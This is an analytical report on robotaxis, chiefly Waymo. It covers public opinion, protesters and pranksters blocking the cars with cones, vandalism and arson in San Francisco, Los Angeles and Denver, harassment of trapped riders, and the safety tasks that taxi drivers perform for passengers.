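But familiarity is not the only possible cause. In 2023 San Franciscans were also judging Cruise, a rival of Waymo that lost its state permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city in 2024, so more of the voters polled in 2025 may have ridden in its cars. Opinion may also be improving in places without robotaxis. Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans in general may be warming to self-driving cars.

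Toronto residents have been surveyed before robotaxi service begins in their city, where Waymo started a test phase in October 2026 and plans to launch in 2028. In the Liaison Strategies survey, reported in HeadTopics' *Poll*, 36 percent supported paid driverless rides and 51 percent opposed them. About 45 percent thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19 percent thought they would make them safer. Differences between these figures and San Francisco's may not reflect familiarity, because the cities and the survey questions also differ. Asking Torontonians the same questions after the launch would be a better test of how familiarity affects opinion.

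None of these polls measures how people behave around robotaxis on the street. A voter who has come to like robotaxis may be more patient with them, or may step out in front of them less carefully.

A single event can also give a whole city the same bad experience, because cars that share software can fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). People had plenty of reason to be annoyed with the stalled cars, but little reason to doubt that robotaxis yield.

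### Why the counts don't show how people have changed

Growing ridership shows that more people are willing to pay for a robotaxi, but it also reflects more cars, longer service hours and new cities. It is weak evidence of how pedestrians and drivers who never ride in robotaxis react to them.

City crash totals are even less informative. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. The article calls this an increase of 2.6 percent, but those figures give 0.4 percent. Pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Most of the traffic behind these totals didn't involve robotaxis, so the totals can't show whether people became more careless around them.

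Complaints and incidents that involve robotaxis are more relevant, but their number depends on the fleet and the software as well as on the public. It can be written as

N = m × b × s,

where m is the number of miles the fleet drives, b is how often per mile someone does something risky in front of a car, and s is the share of those events that end in an incident. Suppose that over two years a fleet triples its mileage, people take twice as many risks per mile, and better software cuts s by two-thirds. The number of incidents then doubles, while the rate per mile falls by a third. A critic could cite the first figure and the operator the second, and neither would reveal that people had become twice as reckless.

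Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret, because people's willingness to report a problem can change. Residents may complain less because the cars block the street less often, or because they no longer expect a complaint to achieve anything.

### Early data and other operators

In the learning example, a pedestrian needs 51 yields to pass the threshold. That takes 11 days at five yields a day, about a year at one a week, and more than four years at one a month. Data from a city's first three months would therefore come mostly from people who are still cautious or curious. An operator that measured pedestrian behavior in Denver in late 2026 would learn little about how pedestrians there will behave in 2029. People also learn faster as the fleet grows, so their behavior may change faster than the first months suggest.

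The reverse can happen too. If early testing by curious people dies down, the first months will look worse than what follows.

The confidence people gain from one company's robotaxis may also be misplaced with another's. In San Francisco, where people have mostly learned from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox launched rides for selected passengers in autumn 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous vehicles*. Suppose the pedestrian who has seen 60 yields now meets a new operator's cars, which yield only 90 percent of the time. If all robotaxis look alike to this pedestrian, they will step out still expecting a 95.7 percent chance that the car will yield.

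None of these studies tested whether people transfer confidence from one operator's cars to another's. The Leeds participants did trust flashing headlights because of what human drivers mean by them, and the Dutch drivers changed their behavior in response to a generic sticker and a fake sensor. Pedestrians may learn to tell operators apart if the cars look different enough. They would find it harder to notice a software update that made one company's cars yield less often, since the cars would look the same.

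## Blocking robotaxis with cones and cars

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi usually delays it for a few seconds. Since 2023, people have also exploited the cars' cautious driving to block them for minutes at a time with traffic cones or parked cars. A cone doesn't damage a robotaxi, but the car stops because a cone usually marks a place where it shouldn't drive.

### Why a harmless object stops the car

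A cone normally means that a road crew, police officer or firefighter wants traffic to keep out. A robotaxi's software can't tell who placed the cone, so it treats it as a hazard or the edge of a closed road, and stops the car if it finds no acceptable way around. An object on the car is another reason to stay stopped, because whoever placed it may still be nearby.

The car then contacts remote assistance, but remote staff can't pick up a cone, so the company may have to send someone. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, disabled cars stayed stuck until a technician came to reset them. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report, implies that someone only had to remove the cone.

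A short calculation shows why the rule makes sense. Write q for the probability that a cone marks a real hazard, H for the average cost of driving on when it does, and D for the cost of stopping when it doesn't. Stopping is the better choice when

q × H > (1 − q) × D, or q > D / (D + H).

If a needless stop costs $100 and driving into a real hazard costs $100,000 on average (both figures are invented), the car should stop whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.1 percent. Stopping is then the right decision even if pranksters have placed 99 of every 100 cones the car meets, although the pranks would cost $9,900 for every real hazard avoided. Engineers set the rule for streets where almost every cone is genuine, but anyone can change that proportion by putting out cones.

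Waymo's cars have gotten stuck at some real obstructions and driven past others. Westword reported that one got stuck amid cones and lane closures on Denver's Colfax Avenue in the summer of 2026, and that the company issued a recall in June after several cars drove into freeway construction zones. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened when a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market?* (2026) describes another that drove past barricades that September while vendors were setting up. If the software ignored suspicious cones more often, the cars would get stuck less often but would probably drive into more work zones.

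Better recognition could ease this trade-off, since road crews don't mark hazards by putting cones on car hoods. People who deliberately block a car are harder to deal with, and The Autopian argues that the only solutions would have the car behave in ways that could be dangerous.

### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against the dominance of cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. In early July 2023 it began its "Week of Cone", in which members disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by putting cones on their hoods. California's Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on 13 July on whether both companies could charge fares and serve the whole city.

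The commission is a state body, which helps explain the tactic. One participant told Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, that the commission was not like the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council. In *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023), another member complained that residents had never consented to being test subjects. The group also thought the cars were unsafe and drained resources from public transport.

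A Mission Local reporter went out with four members on the fourth night and saw them stop three cars. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, counting some cars more than once. The following month, Waymo and Cruise told NPR that they ran about 400 cars between them at night, so even on their best night the members stopped at most one car in 40.

The publicity was far larger, with one post drawing 4.6 million views and some 35 media outlets asking for interviews. The group also invited other people to send in their own conings. By late August, NPR had attributed dozens of incidents to the group. Even if people outside the group had carried out another 50, that would be one for every 92,000 views of the post, though most viewers presumably lived far from any robotaxi.

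The group had rules to limit the disruption. Members avoided stopping cars at bus stops or in the middle of intersections, and tried not to stop cars with passengers. They failed at least once, when a woman behind dark windows shouted that she was inside.

Waymo said the group had misunderstood how its cars worked, called the protest vandalism and promised to notify the police, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. Cruise warned of traffic congestion. SFist (2023) noted that neither company would confirm or deny that a cone could stop a car. Reporters from Mission Local and NPR both saw it happen, so Waymo may have been disputing the group's explanation of why cones stop the cars, not that they do.

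San Francisco's transportation agency refused to endorse anything that might disable more cars, but in the same statement it repeated its complaint that disabled robotaxis were obstructing buses and emergency crews. Police had not said by early July whether coning was a crime, and in August NPR still described its legality as unclear.

The vote was postponed to August, when the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. The same month, the state's motor vehicle department made Cruise halve its fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire truck. Members of Safe Street Rebel kept going out at night after the vote.

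The protesters' strongest evidence was a count by the city's police and fire departments of 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations, for example by running over fire hoses or blocking firehouse driveways. The companies answered that their cars had driven millions of driverless miles without a death or a life-threatening injury. Both claims can be true, because cars that rarely hit anyone can still obstruct emergency crews.

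A car stopped by a traffic cone demonstrates the second problem but is little evidence of the first. Stopping when something unexpected lands on the hood is a fairly safe way to fail, and a protester who causes it adds one more stalled car to the streets. Still, the group had no vote on the commission, and its tactic delayed most people by a few minutes at worst. Whether being heard justified those delays depends on how much say residents should have had, which can't be determined from the companies' crash statistics.

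### The Denver eggings

The man whom Denver police suspect of egging Waymo's cars has made no public demands. According to a police report described in a New York Times article, which is quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he took the cones from his trunk after stopping in front of a Waymo, and sometimes threw the eggs from inside his own car. At least one of the Waymos had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who told the Times that he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

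The count of about 30 incidents seems to predate the headlines. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* traces it to a Waymo investigator who spoke to a detective, and police filed their report in October. Waymo had opened in Denver only in September, so one man would have caused at least three incidents a week. Stumpf still gave that number on 3 December, so it may leave out any incidents in November.

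Waymo sought charges over seven of the incidents. A deputy district attorney called the dispute a civil matter because the eggs had done no damage, but the office softened its position once the story spread. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the office's spokesman, Matt Jablow, as saying that it was collecting evidence of potential damage and would work with the City Attorney to stop the behavior. As of early December, the man had not been publicly identified or charged.

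The legal argument depends largely on how much the eggings cost Waymo. Most reports put its cleaning bill at about $2,000 for 30 incidents, or $67 each. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, which summarizes a Daily Mail article, gives $800 per incident and up to $2,000 with downtime and labor. At $800 each, the total would be $24,000. The summary is the weaker source, but it also reports that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks the losses probably meet the test for criminal mischief.

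In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors had an easier case against a man charged over four incidents. In one, he allegedly dived onto a Waymo's hood and put a cone over its sensors. The others involved slashed or broken parts and a caved-in windshield. *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (Silicon Valley Daily, 2025) lists the charges as vandalism, graded by whether the damage exceeded $400. Prosecutors in both cities thus looked first at damage to the car. That approach is poorly suited to a blockade that causes no damage, however long it holds up the street, although a charge such as obstruction might still apply.

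Denver police could do just as little about the Waymo in the farmers market. They said they had no authority to issue a citation when a car has no driver.

People have long thrown eggs at Waymo's cars. Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars* cites police records from Chandler, near Phoenix, that describe a man in a black car who egged several of them. The backup drivers in those cars did not want police to contact them. In Denver, the cars recorded the Denver man on camera, and a company investigator assembled the incidents into a single case. Better record-keeping could therefore explain part of any apparent rise in such attacks.

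### Protest, prank and grievance

Pranksters block robotaxis because they find it funny or because a crowd is watching. Shortly before 2 a.m. one night in 2025, people in San Francisco's Marina District surrounded a Waymo, and several men climbed on top of it while others cheered. Wang (2025) reports in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* that three of the company's cars stalled before police cleared a path. The car the men climbed on was empty and had no visible damage.

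That October, Riley Walz, a 23-year-old known for technology pranks, went viral after about 50 Waymos were called to one dead-end street. Wilkins explains in *Man Launches “World’s First Waymo DDoS” by Ordering 50 Robotaxis* that a DDoS is a cyberattack that swamps its target with traffic. Enough cars in a narrow street block each other, so Walz didn't need cones.

The three motives should produce different patterns over time. Protesters need an audience and a decision to influence, so their blockades should cluster around votes and permit hearings. They also want others to copy them, and they have reason to be careful, because a coned car that delayed an ambulance would discredit the campaign. The San Francisco group still went out at night after the August vote, so such a campaign can continue after the decision it was meant to influence.

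Pranks seem to be the kind of blocking most likely to decline as the novelty wears off. Videos make them easy to copy, but people who have lived with robotaxis for years may find a stalled one less entertaining. If so, each launch in another city would bring a new round of pranks, and a company expanding quickly could see its national total stay level while the number fell in every older city.

Several outlets infer that the Denver suspect resents losing fares, because the car he drives belongs to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers. The inference is plausible, since the union for Colorado's rideshare drivers had already called Waymo "a serious job security threat", according to Westword (2025). But he has not explained his motive, and the car's ownership is weak evidence of it.

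If he does have a personal grievance, the incidents could continue until he runs out of energy or somebody stops him. Thirty incidents by one person are also almost no evidence of how the rest of Denver reacts to robotaxis. The larger uncertainty is whether others will imitate him. Far more people stand to lose income from robotaxis than belong to any protest group, and their number will grow with the fleet, but only one of them is known to have done this in Denver.

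### What a blocked car costs

Safe Street Rebel estimated that company crews could arrive within ten minutes. Suppose a car blocks the only lane for T minutes, q vehicles a minute arrive behind it, and the queue clears at s vehicles a minute once the lane reopens. If nobody can get past or turn off, the total delay is

½ × q × T² × s / (s − q).

If five vehicles arrive each minute, the queue clears at 30 vehicles a minute and the blockage lasts ten minutes, the total delay is 300 vehicle-minutes, or five hours shared among about 60 vehicles. Delay grows with the square of the blockage time T, so it quadruples if the crew takes twice as long. A 45-minute blockage would cause about 100 hours of delay. On a wider street, most drivers would steer round the car and lose only seconds.

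The company loses staff time and fares. If two people spent half an hour on each rescue, rescuing ten cars in a night would take ten hours of work. Judging by Waymo's ridership and recall figures for 2026, each car gives about 15 to 20 rides a day, so a full day out of service for cleaning could easily lose the company more in fares than the $67 average cleaning bill. Even 30 such days are negligible for a fleet that gives half a million rides a week.

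A rarer but more serious risk is that a stopped robotaxi will obstruct an emergency vehicle. After a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo standing across the street forced an ambulance to find another route, though The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the encounter was not a significant hindrance. A person who places a cone cannot know whether an ambulance is coming. On a street that two emergency vehicles use each day, a 20-minute blockage has roughly a 3 percent chance of obstructing one, and thirty such blockages would obstruct 0.8 emergency vehicles on average.

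## Vandalism, arson and harassment of riders

Robotaxis stop for cones and pedestrians, and they also remain stopped when someone attacks them. People have smashed and burned stationary Waymo cars, and some attackers have threatened the riders inside.

### Chinatown, February 2024

On the evening of 10 February 2024, a Waymo had just completed a drop-off in San Francisco's Chinatown during the Lunar New Year celebrations, according to De Pacina's *14-year-old boy suspected of setting fire to SF Chinatown robotaxi* (2024). Autobody News' *Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Attacked, Set on Fire in San Francisco* reports that a witness, software engineer Michael Vandi, saw somebody jump on the car's hood and break the windshield after a small traffic holdup. He said people cheered when a second person jumped on, and others began breaking the windows. Someone then lit fireworks under and inside the car,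 and the fire destroyed it.

AsAmNews' *Suspect identified in SF Chinatown Waymo arson* (2024) reports that several dozen people were around the car and that no one was injured. The car had no safe way through a crowd that size.

The holdup may have triggered the attack, but the cheering probably does more to explain the fire, because the first person acted alone and the later ones had an approving audience. Mollman (2024) points out in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* that the attack also came months after Cruise's collision with a pedestrian. Some people may therefore already have been hostile to robotaxis.

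Police searched the home of a 14-year-old boy in late March and said they had found evidence linking him to the fire. Local News Matters (2024) reported that prosecutors charged him and left the juvenile probation department to decide whether to arrest him or let him appear in court out of custody. It is unclear how the case ended.

### Los Angeles, June 2025

The Los Angeles fires happened on 8 June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids. Electrek reported that one or more people had apparently ordered several Waymos to the corner of Arcadia and Alameda streets. People slashed the tires, broke the windows and wrote slogans on the cars against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Around 5 p.m., they set the cars on fire. Firefighters couldn't get through the protest, and the cars burned completely.

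In *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*, Ticong (2025) counted at least five burned cars across downtown and Boyle Heights, although 404 Media could not independently confirm a number. Electrek believed Waymo had about 100 cars in the area, so five would be around 5 percent of the local fleet. A Waymo spokesman told Fortune (2025) that riders had got out before the vandalism began and that nobody was harmed.

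NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* links the attacks to the cars' design, which aims to avoid any chance of hitting a pedestrian. If attackers did order the cars, they also exploited the booking system, much as Riley Walz did when he had 50 Waymos sent to a dead-end street. Orders leave a record, so Waymo should be able to tell which accounts they used.

It is unclear whether anyone has faced charges over the burned Waymos. The U.S. Justice Department announced a 37-month sentence for a man who threw rocks and burning debris at highway patrol officers the same evening, but he was convicted of obstructing law enforcement, not of burning robotaxis.

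### East Hollywood, July 2026

The attack in East Hollywood involved one man. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police told local media it happened at about 1:35 p.m. on a Saturday, which would be 11 July. But the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) gives the day as Sunday.

Video shows a man standing on a Waymo with a shattered windshield at a busy intersection. He pulled at a wiper, then climbed onto the roof and tore pieces off the lidar. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* adds that he shouted at the sensor and at nearby traffic while bystanders filmed. The article says traffic stopped, whereas the Los Angeles Times describes cars driving around the stationary Waymo.

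Police arrested a 39-year-old man on suspicion of vandalism. By the following Monday, nobody had explained what provoked him, and it was unclear whether the car had a rider.

A lone attacker is much easier to prosecute than a crowd, especially if he attacks repeatedly. In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism over three days in June, each for more than $400 in damage. The Waymos' cameras had recorded every incident. He pleaded not guilty.

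### What riders have been through

Waymo told KQED that some of the cars in that case had passengers. The man charged in San Francisco in August 2025 is accused of putting a cone over one Waymo's sensors and attacking another that had a passenger inside, according to Hoodline (2025).

Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco with two other people in January 2026 when a man attacked their self-driving car. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report, relays Fulop's account of the attack. The man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot.

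The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that the passengers would be OK with the doors locked. SFist reports that the staff told the group to stay inside. Fulop thought running was too dangerous because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived shortly afterward, and their report supported Fulop's account.

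A longer attack followed on 9 May 2026 in the city's Marina District. One of two men grabbed the bumper of a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Support declined his request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, says that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson, in the front passenger seat, had no way to sound the horn.

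Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experience. He told the Times that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles one May, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after around five minutes. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked, escalated the situation or made him hand over his wallet. He also found it reassuring that the car was recording the men.

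Both judgments make sense given what each rider faced. Sorman-Nilsson's attackers seem to have wanted his belongings, and a locked car with cameras is good protection against robbers in a hurry. Fulop's attacker wanted to hurt the people inside and didn't seem to care who saw him.

### Harassment of women

In autumn 2024, Amina Green was riding alone in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man approached the car at a red light on Mission Street. He and a second man stood in front of it and asked for her phone number, KQED reported, citing the video she posted. She called support staff, who had already seen the men through the car's cameras and asked whether she needed the police. She declined because the men had left by then.

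In the Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), four passengers told the Washington Post about harassment or threats. One was Green, whom the article identifies only as Amina V. Another, Stephanie, was riding home with her sister when several young men in a car followed them, honking and shouting comments about their looks. She did not know how to change the Waymo's route. A 911 dispatcher told her police couldn't send a patrol car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when the Waymo was a minute from her house.

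Stephanie had chosen robotaxis to avoid being alone with a strange man, but afterward she was unsure about using them at night. Green still thought a Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing service, where some drivers had made her uncomfortable. She told 404 Media that she would consider riding again because she expected the technology to make travel safer overall.

Leaving the car can also make things worse. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a video of men jumping on and off a stopped Waymo. A bystander said its female passengers had stepped out in response and were then locked out.

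### Protecting bystanders and trapping passengers

A car that won't move toward a person is less likely to injure someone if its software makes a mistake, but anyone who stands close enough can also stop it from driving its passengers away. The choice is easy when the car is empty. The Chinatown Waymo could have escaped only by pushing through dozens of people, and saving a car doesn't justify the risk of injuring them. The choice is harder when a rider is inside, because staying still also leaves the rider stuck there.

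The car could edge away at walking pace, which is what a frightened taxi driver might do. Someone holding the bumper would probably let go, but someone on the hood could fall under a wheel. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, told the Washington Post that passengers cannot command a car to break road rules, for example by driving at a person in self-defense.

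Software that edged away on its own would also have to distinguish attackers from everyone else who comes close to a car. Suppose that a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, that people come within arm's reach of the car ten times per ride, and that one ride in 100,000 involves an attack. If the software recognizes every attack but misjudges one harmless encounter in 10,000, the share of its alarms that are real is

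5 / (5 + 500) ≈ 1 percent.

The car would start moving next to harmless people about 500 times a week, and some of them might be children or police officers. These numbers are invented, but false alarms would still be a problem as long as attacks are rare. Requiring the rider to press an emergency button first would prevent most of them, though a drunk or malicious rider could press it too.

A remote employee could look through the cameras before the car moved. A Waymo spokesman told the Washington Post that support staff can change a car's next stop or destination but can't choose its route. Koopman told Gazetteer SF that he doubted call-center workers should drive cars out of danger, because they would need more time to understand the situation than the rider has. He thought a specialist crisis team with full driving control might work better, but the industry isn't ready to say who would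 be responsible for the team's actions. Hackers could also attack a system that allowed remote steering.

Koopman's point about time applies best to sudden threats. In October 2024, a man knocked on the window of a Waymo at a red light, briefly showed the rider what looked like a knife and walked off before the rider could call anyone. But Fulop waited six minutes and Watson ten, which was long enough for a trained employee to assess either situation, although the car would still have had to move with a person touching it.

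An alarm is much less dangerous if it goes off by mistake. The car could sound its horn, flash its lights or announce that it had called the police. It is uncertain whether this would drive attackers away. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a field experiment in which a small robot asked people abusing it to stop, and their responses were mixed. The researchers warn that such a request may encourage abusers who find it funny. Noise might also draw a crowd, which happened to help in Fulop's case but made things worse in Chinatown. The bully-proof car that Cooper and colleagues tested would not help here, because it punished people by blocking their way, which is what these attackers want.

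Calling the police carries little physical risk, but officers may arrive too late. Riders can press an emergency button in Waymo's app to have support contact law enforcement. The company could also send dispatchers the car's live position, which might have helped Stephanie because her Waymo was moving. Changing the destination to a police station would have helped her too, and the app already allows it, so giving riders clearer instructions would be an easy improvement.

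Video from the car could help police after an attack, but Waymo refused to give Stephanie or Watson its recordings. The attack on Watson's ride left him fearing for his life, but police classified it as "malicious mischief", treating it as damage to Waymo's property. Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo pressed charges as the owner of the damaged car. Sharing video more freely would help riders, but it would also strengthen the complaint that robotaxis are a surveillance network.

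For now, riders' main protection is a locked door, which may be enough against fists or an attempted robbery but not against fire. No one was in the cars that burned in Chinatown or, according to Waymo, in Los Angeles. If someone set fire to an occupied car, staying inside would become the most dangerous choice, and support staff would have to recognize this within seconds.

### Why people attack robotaxis

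One explanation is that people feel freer to attack a machine because it can't suffer. In a field experiment in *Too good to be true*, several people stole from a robot or touched it aggressively, but nobody did so to a human in the same role. The researchers could not tell which of the many differences between the robot and the human caused this. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reviews earlier findings that people feel less empathy for an abused robot than for an abused person, and less for mechanical-looking robots than for humanlike ones. Cars with spinning sensors look very mechanical, so people may feel little empathy for them.

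We can learn only a little about robotaxis from this research. Much of it concerns small or simulated robots. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), for example, measured verbal abuse of a virtual robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines robot abuse as behavior toward robots that resembles aggression between people. Shouting at a robotaxi's lidar fits that definition, but slashing its tires may be ordinary vandalism.

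People also attack occupied cars, so the absence of a human victim can't be the whole explanation. Fulop's attacker threatened the passengers because they were paying for the ride. Empty cars may still attract worse attacks. Waymo's California cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so the explanation would gain support if empty cars suffered far more than half of the serious attacks. The comparison would need to match occupied and empty cars by time of day and location, because empty cars may wait in different places.

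Fear of losing jobs is a popular explanation, but there is less direct evidence for it. *Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2023) compares today's attackers with the machine wreckers of the 19th century and notes that some people hold robots responsible for lost jobs. Futurism's *People Are Brutally Assaulting Robots. Experts Want to Know Why* presents economic anxiety as a hypothesis, alongside psychologist Agnieszka Wykowska's suggestion that people treat robots as outsiders. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Washington Post that people are tired and fearful of technology that "seems to be coming at them from all sides". The angry man's remark about giving money to a robot is a single comment that fits any of these explanations.

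Waymo's cars are also easy to recognize by their sensor domes. Someone angry with technology companies can't easily reach an executive or a data center, but may see one of these cars several times a day. Researchers could test whether visibility matters by comparing attacks per mile on Waymo's cars with those on robotaxis that look like ordinary cars. The comparison would be imperfect because companies also differ in reputation and in how their cars drive.

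The cars' cameras may be another reason for hostility. 404 Media raised the issue in its report on the Los Angeles fires, and demonstrators who fear arrest or deportation have reason to dislike a vehicle that films the street. But the slogans that reporters quoted from the burned cars were against ICE and did not mention Waymo or its cameras. Rioters also burned a highway patrol vehicle that day, and Electrek described looting and general property damage. General unrest therefore explains much of what happened in Los Angeles, though the cars may have been among the targets because they tend to stop and were easy to order.

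Oravec adds that videos of attacks can prompt imitation and spread methods for disabling robots. She also describes a security robot that had patrolled a parking garage in Hayward, California, for ten months when a stranger knocked it down and kicked it. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that people attack robots only while they are new.

### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have published a count of attacks per mile or per ride. Oravec wrote in 2023 that figures on the extent of attacks on robots were apparently unavailable. Waymo called harassment of riders "extremely rare" in 2024 and the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence" in 2026, but neither report included a number. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF found no report of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed. Watson's case in 2026 came close because he may have been cut, although his attackers hit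 the car rather than him.

A company could truthfully call attacks and serious harassment of riders "rare" even if they happened several times a week. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. If one ride in a million involved such an incident, there would have been 15 cases that year. At one in 100,000, there would have been 150, or about three a week. We can't tell from press reports which rate is closer to the truth, because many victims may never contact a journalist.

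Online videos overrepresent serious attacks. Suppose that people shout at or block a fleet's cars 1,000 times and seriously attack them 10 times. If 1 percent of the minor incidents and 80 percent of the attacks end up online, viewers will see 10 videos of minor incidents and 8 of attacks. Almost half of the videos would show a serious attack, although only about 1 percent of the incidents were serious.

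A comparison with taxis would have to include the driver. Write a for the risk per ride that outsiders pose to a robotaxi passenger, b for the same risk in a taxi, and d for the risk that the taxi driver poses. The robotaxi is safer from crime and harassment when

a < b + d.

A taxi driver can usually escape from an attacker, so passengers may well face less risk from people outside the car in a taxi than in a robotaxi. However, women such as Green and Stephanie chose robotaxis because of the risk of harassment by drivers. Stories of trapped passengers provide no evidence about that risk. A fair comparison would also include attacks on taxi drivers, since a robotaxi has no driver to attack.

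Buses are harder to compare with robotaxis because they carry many passengers at once. An attack on a bus affects more people, but each of them is less isolated, and the result would depend on whether incidents were counted per vehicle mile or per passenger trip. For any such comparison, operators would have to report every incident in which someone struck, entered or deliberately blocked an occupied car, along with how long it lasted and whether the rider was hurt. Waymo should already have most of that information from its cameras and support calls.

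## Passengers as a safety factor

Riders can also endanger themselves and the people around the car. In an ordinary taxi, the driver prevents some of this almost without thinking, by telling a passenger to wait for a cyclist or waking one who has fallen asleep.

### What a taxi driver does besides driving

California requires robotaxi companies to explain how they protect their passengers. Waymo's plan from January 2026 is in *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), the exhibits to a complaint that the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed against the company that March. The plan describes the measures Waymo's cars and staff are supposed to take, but not how well they work. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg story from July 2026, covers some of what happens when riders don't behave as expected.

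| The driver's job | Who or what does it in a Waymo |
|---|---|
| Checking belts | Sensors and automatic alerts, then remote staff over the speakers |
| Choosing where people get out | Software, with some say for the rider |
| Warning riders about cyclists | The car's sensors and an alert |
| Shutting a door left open | Nobody in the car, so the company pays a gig worker nearby |
| Turning away a child | Nobody at the door, though account holders confirm that they are adults when they sign up |
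| Dealing with smoking or mess | Cameras and remote staff, then fees |
| Noticing illness | Software that flags unusual activity, then remote staff, who can call 911 |
| Lifting luggage | Nobody |

Remote staff can do most of the talking that a driver did, but they can't touch anyone or anything. They also respond more slowly than a driver. Waymo says they typically answer a rider's call within 60 seconds, which is fast enough to help with a lost phone but far too slow to prevent a collision with a cyclist.

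Reminders don't always get riders to buckle up in time. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed Chinese passengers and took 22 rides themselves. On one ride, the car repeatedly reminded the researcher to fasten the seat belt but set off before the researcher had done so. A human driver might also set off too early, but could stop on noticing the unfastened belt.

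### From the stopping place to the open door

The risk of a crash with an opening door depends partly on where the car stops. Waymo's software chooses a spot by weighing the parking rules, the passenger's convenience and the effect on traffic. If the car stops to the left of a bike lane, the passengers' shortest way to the sidewalk crosses the path of cyclists coming from behind.

The timing is tight. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers about 5.6 m every second. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 3 m/s², the cyclist needs

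5.6 + 5.6²/(2 × 3) ≈ 11 m

to stop, a distance that takes about two seconds to ride. If a door opens when the cyclist is closer than that, the only way to avoid it is to swerve. Suppose one cyclist passes every minute and a rider opens the door without looking. The chance that somebody is within those two seconds is 2/60, or about 3 percent.

Waymo's cars warn riders with a sound and an on-screen message if the sensors detect someone approaching. A cyclist 30 m away is more than five seconds from the door, so the sensors could give enough notice. But the plan describes the alert as coming when the rider opens the door. If it starts only then, a rider already pushing the door has a fraction of a second to react and stop. A taxi driver who checks the mirror can say "wait" before anyone reaches for the handle.

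Waymo has added other protections. A symbol on the roof sensor shows people outside that a rider is getting out, and riders who don't like the stopping place can have the car pull ahead to the next suitable one. The company could go further and hold the door shut until any approaching cyclist has passed. But the lock might also trap riders in a fire, so it would need a release that a frightened person could find.

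Human drivers don't prevent all of these crashes either. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) cites city research that counted 203 door collisions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2015, or about 50 a year. Hoodline gives an average of 55 injuries a year for 2014 to 2019. Most of these collisions and injuries predate public robotaxi rides in the city, and many presumably happened when drivers of parked cars opened their own doors.

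### Door crashes in the federal reports

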